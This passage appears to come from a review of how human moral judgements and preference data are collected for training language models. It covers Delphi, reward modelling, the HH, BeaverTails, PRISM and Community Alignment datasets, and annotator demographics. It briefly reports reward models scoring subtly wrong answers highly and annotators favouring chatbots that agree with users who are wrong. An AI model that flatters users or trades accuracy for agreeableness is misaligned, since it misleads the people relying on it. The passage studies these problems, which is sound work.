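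*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) examined Delphi's failures more closely. To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to form statements like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those on socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. It rejected none about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the rejections may have reflected how the world is rather than how it should be.

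This test is fairly easy because its statements about rights are worded formally. Users of Delphi's public demo had found errors in its answers to less formal queries, including ones about Black people walking towards someone at night. Jiang and colleagues had crowd workers check and correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 demo queries, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Delphi+, a version also trained on these answers, rejected 0.7% of the rights statements.

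Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It called a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Its verdicts could also be inconsistent. It disapproved of plain cases of mass killing, but mentioning a benefit could mislead it. The researchers give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which they say a person would reason through easily.

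### From what people say to what ought to be done

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticised the first version of the Delphi preprint in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued that a model for predicting moral judgements would be unsafe at any level of accuracy. The revised preprint and the 2025 paper both contain material that answers some of their objections, though the 2025 paper cites them only once.

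Talat and colleagues object that a few words seldom contain enough context for a moral judgement. In one of Delphi's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or belong to the victim. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi could use context on 259 situations, which they wrote by adding details to simple actions. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, against 75.4% for the best version of GPT-3. For instance, it rated ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as acceptable after a fight with that friend. These results show that Delphi can often use details that a user supplies, but they don't answer the objection, because Delphi still gives a verdict when the decisive detail is missing.

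Talat and colleagues argue that many items in the data are not moral judgements. Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. It output "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon drinking coffee and for a pregnant woman drinking it, though the first is a religious matter and the second a medical one. Jiang and colleagues reply that they included social norms on purpose, because some moral psychologists see no coherent line between morality and convention. That is a reasonable defence of including etiquette, but not of including advice about allergies. Social Chemistry's categories could help, since they separate advice from morality, and Forbes and colleagues had suggested that later users might filter by category.

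The most important objection is that Delphi moves from description to prescription. A survey can show that most respondents consider an action wrong, but Delphi simply outputs "it's wrong", which Talat and colleagues consider a moral judgement in itself, whatever its makers intended. Delphi also treats the average opinion as correct. Averaging works when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox has a true weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. Moral questions have no such measurable answer, and majorities can be badly wrong. Talat and colleagues mention the hostility to Roma common in parts of Europe and the past acceptance of slavery. Societies gave up such views through argument and dissent, and a model that issues verdicts gives its users no way to take part in that process.

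Jiang and colleagues answered in the preprint that Delphi is purely descriptive and that drawing prescriptions from it would take further arguments. In 2025 they added that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions. These statements don't settle the matter, because people can use a description as a standard, as Jiang and colleagues did when they had Delphi choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model. Some of them also worked on a project that used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions.

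The philosopher John Rawls, whose work Jiang and colleagues used as the framework for Delphi, offers a better reply. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for shared principles in many people's judgements of particular cases. In 1971 he argued that the process must also run in the other direction, so that principles of justice can overrule common opinions. Jiang and colleagues accept this and describe Delphi as only the bottom-up half of the process, so in effect they agree with their critics that crowd opinion is not enough.

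For the top-down half, Jiang and colleagues built a prototype, Delphi-Hybrid. It collects Delphi's verdicts on a whole situation, its parts and paraphrases of it, along with the results of applying ten moral rules such as "do not kill". Software then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict each other, giving extra weight to Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases, and takes a majority vote within that set. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on difficult queries from the public demo but fell by 2.0 on the Norm Bank. People still have to choose the rules, and Jiang and colleagues say they used those of the philosopher Bernard Gert as a demonstration, not an endorsement. Critics can dispute specific written rules, which they cannot do with Delphi's parameters.

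The objection is much weaker against the data than against the model. Talat and colleagues accept that a representative collection of judgements could be useful for describing what a population believes. Social Chemistry contains the estimates a model would need to report, for example, that about half of American crowd workers would probably expect agreement with a rule. But Jiang and colleagues describe taking the rule, action, situation and judgement from the dataset, without the estimate of agreement. Delphi could therefore learn as firm a verdict from a rule that half the population would reject as from one that nearly everyone accepts.

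### Matching the crowd as a test

Researchers have also used Social Chemistry to examine general-purpose language models. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used 400 rules that had 50 annotators each, from a pool of 100 people. They asked 11 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama, what share of people would probably agree with each rule. They numbered the five permitted answers from 0 to 4 and measured the gap for each rule:

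distance = |most common human answer − model's answer|

If most annotators chose "75–90%" and a model chose "about 50%", the distance is 1. The researchers averaged this distance for each demographic group, using the group's most common answer. People aged 18 to 29 were the closest age group for nine of the 11 models, and people earning $75,000 to $100,000 were the closest income group for eight. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children.

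These findings are weaker evidence of a bias towards the young and well-off than they may seem. Young adults are less likely to have married or had children, so the results for age, marriage and children partly repeat each other. A list of the closest groups also doesn't show how much closer they were. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average distance was between 1.7 and 1.9 with a plain list of answers, depending on the source of the rules, but between 0.5 and 0.7 when a table explained the answers. Since the question was about other people's opinions, a small distance means that a model and a group gave similar estimates of public opinion, not that they share moral views. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the human answers from 2019 and 2020.

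Galarnyk and colleagues also compared agreement among the models with agreement among the people. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.11 and 0.16 for the models, depending on the prompt, and −0.03 for the people. The researchers worry that models may leave out minority views. A negative alpha doesn't always mean serious disagreement, but if it does here, the most common human answer is an unreliable standard for judging a model.

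Most tests of moral competence nevertheless rely on a standard of this kind. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of a model's reasoning, and only three tested whether it could tell that it needed more information. In nearly all 69, the test designers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. For example, a title about uninviting a friend who insulted the marriage already mentions the insult, whereas an assistant reading someone's messages would have to notice it among everything else in them.

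Snoswell and colleagues argue that outside extreme cases there is no correct verdict to match, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. Combining their answers doesn't solve the problem, since the result depends on the method and can be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla discuss the wedding. Ana believes that the friend insulted the marriage and that such an insult justifies withdrawing the invitation, so she approves. Ben disapproves because he believes the insult happened but doesn't consider it serious enough. Carla considers it serious enough but disapproves because she doubts that it happened. A majority then believes that the friend insulted the marriage, and a majority believes that such an insult justifies withdrawing the invitation, yet a majority also disapproves of withdrawing it.

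Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They also want tests of whether users can steer a model towards different moral views within that range. Only 13 of the 69 evaluations tested this.

Accepting a range of answers would allow for disagreement, but someone has to decide where that range ends. On clear cases like those in ETHICS, near-unanimous answers from a crowd may be a good enough guide. They would be a poor guide on the treatment of Roma in a place where most annotators share the local prejudice, and nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the crowd agrees because the case is clear or because it shares a prejudice.

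## Collecting preferences between model answers

People usually ask a chatbot for advice, a summary or a joke rather than a verdict like Delphi's, and many different answers would do. It is hard to write a rule for which answer is best, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers have collected hundreds of thousands of these choices to train language models.

### From a choice to a reward

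*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered a widely used open dataset. A crowd worker typed a message to a language model, saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there, choosing again at every turn. Each choice gave the researchers a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

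The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for any answer. Most developers link this number to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and the chance that A wins rises as its lead grows.

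Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check the comment that Ana, Ben and Carla labelled ("Us queers said this would happen, you clowns") before posting it. Answer A advises against the word "queers", and answer B leaves it alone. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A, training looks for the rewards that make these choices most probable, which means minimising

loss = −70 × log(P) − 30 × log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance that A wins. The minimum is at P = 0.70, so the fitted gap r(A) − r(B) is log(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85.

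A chatbot trained only to maximise this reward will always give answer A, even if the gap were only 0.01, so the preference of the other 30% has no effect on what it writes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If the original model gave only these two answers, equally often, the odds of A over B after training are exp(0.85 / w), where w is the weight of the penalty. The chatbot gives A 70% of the time when w is 1, but gives B only about once in 4,800 answers when w is 0.1.

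The gap also doesn't show who the 30% are. It would be 0.85 whether 30 queer annotators firmly preferred B or all 100 annotators were nearly indifferent and each chose A seven times out of ten. Anthropic's interface let workers record how strong a preference was, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

*MixDPO* (2026) proposes a training method that allows the strength of preferences to vary. It treats Anthropic's data as a relatively uniform control case because they contain no demographic information. This uniformity is an assumption, since nobody can tell whether groups disagreed without records of who answered.

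### Separating helpfulness from safety

Anthropic collected its safety data separately. Workers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and they chose the more *harmful* of its two answers. Each conversation continued from that answer, so the data contain many examples of bad behaviour and few of how to handle a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues later advised others against this design.

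The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They kept workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, without checking how those workers chose between answers. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of choices, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. The reward model had a similar weakness. When given two human-written answers about US presidential elections, it scored a detailed one with subtle errors much higher than one that admitted ignorance.

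A reward model trained on only one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. This is unsurprising, since the most useful reply to someone planning a robbery is also the most harmful. Annotators who make a single choice between two answers have to settle that conflict themselves, so their choice can't show it.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2023) took provocative questions, mostly from Anthropic's data, and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer them. More than 70 crowd workers first checked the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, and "controversial topics, politics". They judged each pair as a whole, so a hostile question with a harmless answer counted as safe. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Accurate instructions for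 making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

This gave the researchers 361,903 comparisons for each quality. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings, then trained a chatbot to raise the reward while keeping the cost down. GPT-4 preferred the new chatbot to the original 86% of the time for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. For a chatbot trained on one combined ranking, the figures were 65% and 69%. The two chatbots also differed in their training algorithm, so separate rankings may not explain the whole improvement.

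Annotators agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, the last two figures give kappas of about 0.25 and 0.22, well below the scores near 0.5 that are common for offensive language. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators, all college-educated, had similar cultural backgrounds, but these annotators decided what counted as discrimination and hate speech for everyone the answers mentioned.

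A year later, the same group extended this work in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which used 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Minor harm passes without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professionals or the government, and severe harm is widespread and lasting. A developer can therefore set different responses for an insult and for a plan to poison a water supply. The dataset has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate rankings and some with a combined one. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and only about 28 people labelled the data, jointly with an AI system. The researchers say that joint labelling made the labels more consistent, but some of the consistency may come from annotators accepting the system's suggestions.

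### Recording who made the choice

For OpenAssistant (2023), volunteers rather than paid crowd workers wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's replies, and ranked the replies. The volunteers were not a cross-section of the public, however. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives figures that appear to describe them: 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. The review adds that many preference judgements come from very small pools of annotators, who sometimes work for the developer itself.

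For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded whose preferences they were collecting. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then had up to six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

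Raters had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their ratings are personal opinions, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive data. Ratings also show how much better one answer seemed than another, unlike a simple choice between them. However, Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgements.

Because each rating is linked to the person who gave it, Kirk and colleagues could simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They found the model that each random subset of participants rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited other people. Small subsets often picked a model that the wider population liked less. When only men chose, the model usually suited other participants less well. Compared with a representative group, a group of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US population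 slightly better on average but suited non-white Americans less well.

No model's answer was the favorite most of the time. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer alongside three others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Part of the reason is presumably that the quality of a model's answers varies by chance.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked through one crowdsourcing platform. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% were white and more than 40% came from the UK and the US. The models they rated date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are no longer useful for choosing between chatbots. The record of who preferred what has stayed more useful, and researchers were still training models on it in 2026.

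### What happens when all the answers are alike

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help if none of the answers on offer is the one they want. The Meta study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) tested how often this happens.

The survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the US. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and each participant saw 20 of them in a local language. For each prompt, participants chose between four short answers. The researchers had picked three of these to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. The fourth was the default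 answer of Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B.

Most of the prompts, and all of the main analysis, concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (diversity, equality, taking part in decisions). Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A participant's position on each dimension was the average score of their choices on it.

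Positions varied widely around the middle in every country. The five countries looked much alike, which is surprising because the two dimensions are known to separate countries in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests are less divisive than survey questions about God or abortion.

They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, which answered freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' positions were both secular-rational and self-expressive. To compare them with people, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each dimension. Only 41% of participants scored at least that high on both. This percentage measures the overlap in values, not the share of answers that people liked. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly,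 and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% looks less alarming given that the main analysis leaves out cases where participants chose Llama's default answer, which they did 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given those values two of the four options. Still, many people evidently found a typical model answer acceptable, for its values or perhaps just for its style. With the default included, people's positions shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

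The models' similarity is a problem for anyone collecting preferences. Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness (the "temperature") in its choice of words. The runs are independent, so a kind of answer that the model rarely gives will seldom appear. A model that gave a traditional answer 4% of the time would include at least one in only 15% of four-answer sets, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. In the study, an average of 15% of sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. Using several models adds little variety when they all favor similar values.

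Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask the model once for four answers "that represent diverse values" instead of running it four times. The model can avoid repeating itself because each answer is generated with the earlier ones in its context. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new method, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

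To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o act as an annotator who held a given value and pick the candidate answer closest to it. They then trained two Llama models on the picks in four ways. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama with one of these, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to the value than the original model's, so 50% means training made no difference.

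| Value | Candidates from one model, independent | Candidates from 21 models, independent | Candidates from one model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The middle column, which uses PRISM's original answers, shows that the model learned little about traditional values even from the most varied open dataset of its time. Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model size. GPT-4o, the judge, matched the researchers' own labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Its errors matter less here because it both made the picks and scored the results. Models trained on independent samples mostly failed to learn even GPT-4o's own preferences.

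### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used this method to build a new preference dataset, Community Alignment. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, a separate group from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. A data-labelling company hired them and paid between $28 and $90 an hour. The researchers supplied some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others. At each turn, the annotators chose one of four answers, with instructions to follow only their own opinion.

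| Dataset | Annotators | Who or what wrote the answers | What annotators decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | 115, about 20 of whom did most of the work | Anthropic's models | which of two answers is more helpful, or more harmful |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | volunteers | volunteers | how several replies rank |
| BeaverTails (2023) | more than 70 crowd workers | Alpaca-7B | type of harm, and separate ranks for helpfulness and harmlessness |
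| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | about 28, with an AI system | three Alpaca models | the same, plus severity and some combined choices |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 21 models | a score from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 people in five countries | Llama 3.3 70B | which of four answers they prefer |

Two-thirds of the comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' dataset are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written reason. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. In Anthropic's data and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so researchers could not directly observe a 70–30 split in preferences. DICES, a set of safety ratings, was the only earlier dataset of this kind that Zhang and colleagues knew of in which several people judged the same item.

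The annotators were less representative than the survey participants, and Zhang and colleagues explain why. All needed some English because the instructions were in English. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not correct for education. Only 9% of the Americans in that subset had no education beyond secondary school.

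The choice of topics is a bigger limitation for the questions in the earlier sections. The researchers told Llama to avoid hate speech, politics, mental health and civil rights when it wrote the supplied prompts. Annotators could bring up these subjects themselves, but few of the prompts with ten or more answers cover them. The dataset is therefore a poor source on how people want a chatbot to handle a slur.

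It also samples by nation rather than by the communities that abusive language affects. The published breakdowns cover age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, but not sexual orientation, religion or disability, so they don't show which answers queer annotators prefer. About five of the 672 American annotators gave their gender as something other than male or female, too few to reveal a pattern.

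### Work since Community Alignment

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a team at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used Community Alignment and other preference data to examine whether annotators reward flattery. Three of the team also co-wrote the Community Alignment study. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

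A preference for agreeable answers matters more when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what the question is. Their comparison can't separate these causes, since the datasets differ in all three. The datasets also differ in the answers they offer. In Community Alignment, 70% of the pairs were equally agreeable, so annotators often couldn't choose or reject an answer for being the more agreeable one.

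Agarwal and colleagues use an existing survey of values instead of recruiting annotators. The survey has nationally representative samples in 92 countries, and they take 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They give a language model each respondent's profile and answers to related questions, such as whether children should learn independence or obedience. The model then writes a user's request, an answer that fits the respondent's values and an answer that doesn't. This produces about 500,000 synthetic comparisons.

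Models trained on the data for single countries moved closer to those countries' scores in a separate study of cultural values, and did better than models trained on Community Alignment. In a further test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values. This was a favourable test, since the researchers used the prompts on which the two models differed most, and people may not want the answer they consider typical of their country. The researchers could not repeat the test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, which the survey had reached, because they could not find enough people there on the crowdsourcing platform. Another reason for caution is that, in the Meta survey, value dimensions that separate countries in opinion surveys did not separate them when people chose between everyday answers.

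A more common approach is to train a separate model for each country on choices people actually made. *PALMs* (2026) does this with Community Alignment, after translating everything into English to remove language differences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to train reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. It tests each model by comparing its ranking of the possible answers to survey questions with how many people in its country gave each answer.

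Starting from a finished chatbot may make this harder. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined language models' internal activity as they processed PRISM's answers. In a model without preference training, preferred and rejected answers formed two distinct clusters on average, but after such training the clusters were much closer together or indistinguishable. The paper takes this as a sign that a model tuned to one set of preferences judges another poorly. The evidence is indirect, since the averages can move together while the model still represents the difference in another form.

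With a separate reward model for each country, the majority in that country decides which answer scores higher. If 70% of Chilean participants prefer answer A, the reward model for Chile has the same gap of 0.85 as before, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that reward will never give the other 30% the answer they prefer.

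## Who the annotators are and how much it matters

Training a reward model for each country makes sense only if people in one country answer more like each other than like people elsewhere. Recruiting annotators by race, gender or sexuality depends on a similar assumption. Groups differ in what they find offensive, but people within a group usually differ much more, and researchers disagree about what dataset makers should do in response.

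### Where annotators come from

Small projects often use annotators who are close at hand. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets in their dataset themselves, and the 17 annotators of *ToxiREX* were all university staff or students, eight of them taking a bachelor's degree in AI. Of the 16 who reported their experience, 11 had never been a target of toxic language. In-house annotators are easy to train and can discuss hard cases, which suits *ToxiREX*'s long questionnaire. But with only three people per language, any blind spot they share will affect the labels.

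Larger projects usually recruit through online platforms, whose users are not representative of the public. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, recruited 641 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They screened applicants to get a racially and politically diverse sample, yet 85% of the participants were white, 13% were Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by two to one. Some teams have deliberately chosen workers with liberal views, which Sap and colleagues say was the case for several hate speech datasets, including *Social Bias Frames*.

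International samples have other gaps. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of English comments. The researchers wanted at least 15% of each region's sample to be over 50, an age group that uses crowdsourcing platforms less, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 10% were. They found only 43 people in South Korea and 57 in Qatar. More than two-thirds of the "North American" participants lived in Canada. All participants had to report a high level of English, which is unusual in many of these countries.

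Commercial developers often hire through data-labelling companies, as Meta did for Community Alignment. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues on the same 4,309 people, reports that workers in the Global South do a disproportionate share of crowd work. The websites that use English-language toxicity filters are presumably concentrated in North America, so the people who label comments often live on a different continent from those whose comments get filtered.

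### Pay, time and checks

The participants in *D3CODE* rated 40 comments in a median of 13 minutes, or about 20 seconds each, and their pay was above the market rate. Where pay is per task, a worker who stops to look up an unfamiliar word earns less per hour. Workers may also lose pay for disagreeing with others, as they could under the managers Harvey and colleagues describe. That gives them a reason to guess the majority's answer instead of giving their own, and the resulting agreement would look like high-quality annotation.

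Davani and colleagues checked for carelessness by mixing in five obviously harmless comments and removing anyone who failed on them. This catches people who click at random, but a worker who rated every comment "not offensive at all" would pass. Some of the low ratings in such data could therefore come from inattention rather than tolerance.

Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message", an option that many datasets lack. Women chose it for 5% of comments and men for 3%. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for 6%, three times as often as people in sub-Saharan Africa, although the comments were in English. Perhaps native speakers notice more often that they are missing a reference, or perhaps workers whose eligibility depends on good English are reluctant to admit confusion. Without this option, people who don't understand a comment have to guess,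 and the dataset includes their guesses as labels.

Chance differences in which annotators receive which texts can also create misleading patterns in the ratings. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language and found that, in one of them, texts full of slang and misspellings had happened to go to more Hindu annotators than usual. These annotators tended to rate the texts as not hateful. A reader who saw only the ratings could mistake this for a religious difference in attitudes to slang, and a language model trained on those ratings might treat misspelling as a sign of harmlessness.

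### Beliefs and race in the United States

Sap and colleagues ran two studies of how annotators' traits were related to their ratings. In one, all 641 participants rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black without swearing, five contained harmless swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among, but not unique to, African Americans. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

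The correlations between annotators' traits and their ratings of the anti-Black posts are shown below. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the trait predicts the rating perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help in a linear prediction.

| Annotator's trait | Rating of offensiveness | Rating of racism |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
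| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Is altruistic | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Values tradition | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Race mattered much less than racist beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts. The offensiveness gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. Based on squared correlations, racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while the difference between Black and white participants accounts for about 1%.

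The result for racist beliefs partly reflects the choice of questions. The scale that measured these beliefs covers denial of racial inequality, and one of the five posts asserts that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with the scale's statements more or less agrees with that post, and so is unlikely to call it racist. Still, a labeling project that records only annotators' race would miss the trait that best predicts their answers.

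The researchers expected white participants to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black participants did, but there was no significant difference. Participants with racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and attitudes to the dialect vary among them, so recruiting annotators by race may not supply the knowledge a team wants. A team can also supply some of that knowledge by telling annotators which dialect a tweet is probably in.

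The other study more closely resembled how teams build real datasets. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing collections, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. The associations were in the same direction but much weaker. Annotators who scored one standard deviation higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts only about 0.19 lower for racism. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, most clearly when the posts contained a reclaimed form of the N-word. The weaker results may be more realistic, since the 15 posts in the larger study were hand-picked to be clear cases. But the 173-person study also measured each belief with a single question, a crude measure that makes any real association look smaller.

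### Raters from the groups that comments mention

Researchers at Google tested more directly whether belonging to a group changes how people rate comments about it. They gave 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Two-thirds of the comments mentioned one of the two groups. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, giving 382,500 sets of ratings.

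On average, the pools rated comments very similarly. The control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ raters', so if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. African American and control raters did not differ significantly on toxicity. The gaps were wider for threats. The control raters' odds of calling a comment a threat were 18% lower than the LGBTQ raters' and 29% lower than the African American raters'. Control raters were a little more likely than African American raters to call a comment an insult.

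The averages are close partly because the pools disagreed in both directions. On about one comment in eight, a community pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. All five control raters, but no African American raters, flagged a sarcastic remark that a suspect wasn't brown enough to count as a terrorist. Every African American rater, but no control rater, flagged a comment pointing out that a news story had left out a killer's race. Four of five control raters flagged someone's statement of fear for gay relatives, but no LGBTQ rater did.

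Those examples come from the most extreme cases, and with five raters per pool, some one-point gaps would appear by chance even between two pools drawn from the same population. But chance alone wouldn't explain why comments that mentioned one of the groups made up 71% of those with a large gap and 49% of those with none. A team with a limited budget would therefore gain most by sending community raters the comments about their community.

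The direction in which the labels would move is harder to predict. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside a group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The LGBTQ result is the opposite of the Google average. So a developer can't correct a dataset by assuming that outsiders always overlook harm or always exaggerate it.

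DICES applies the same idea to chatbots. Its raters judged the safety of two sets of conversations between people and AI systems. One set has 350 conversations with 123 raters each, and the other has 990 with about 73 each. That is enough raters to compare groups on a single conversation. In an ordinary dataset with five raters per text, a group that makes up 13% of the pool would have no rater on half of the texts. An analysis of DICES by Homan and colleagues, which Maurer and colleagues cite, found that combinations of traits mattered, particularly race with gender. Comparing all men with all women, or all Black with all white raters, can hide such differences.

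### Offensiveness in 21 countries

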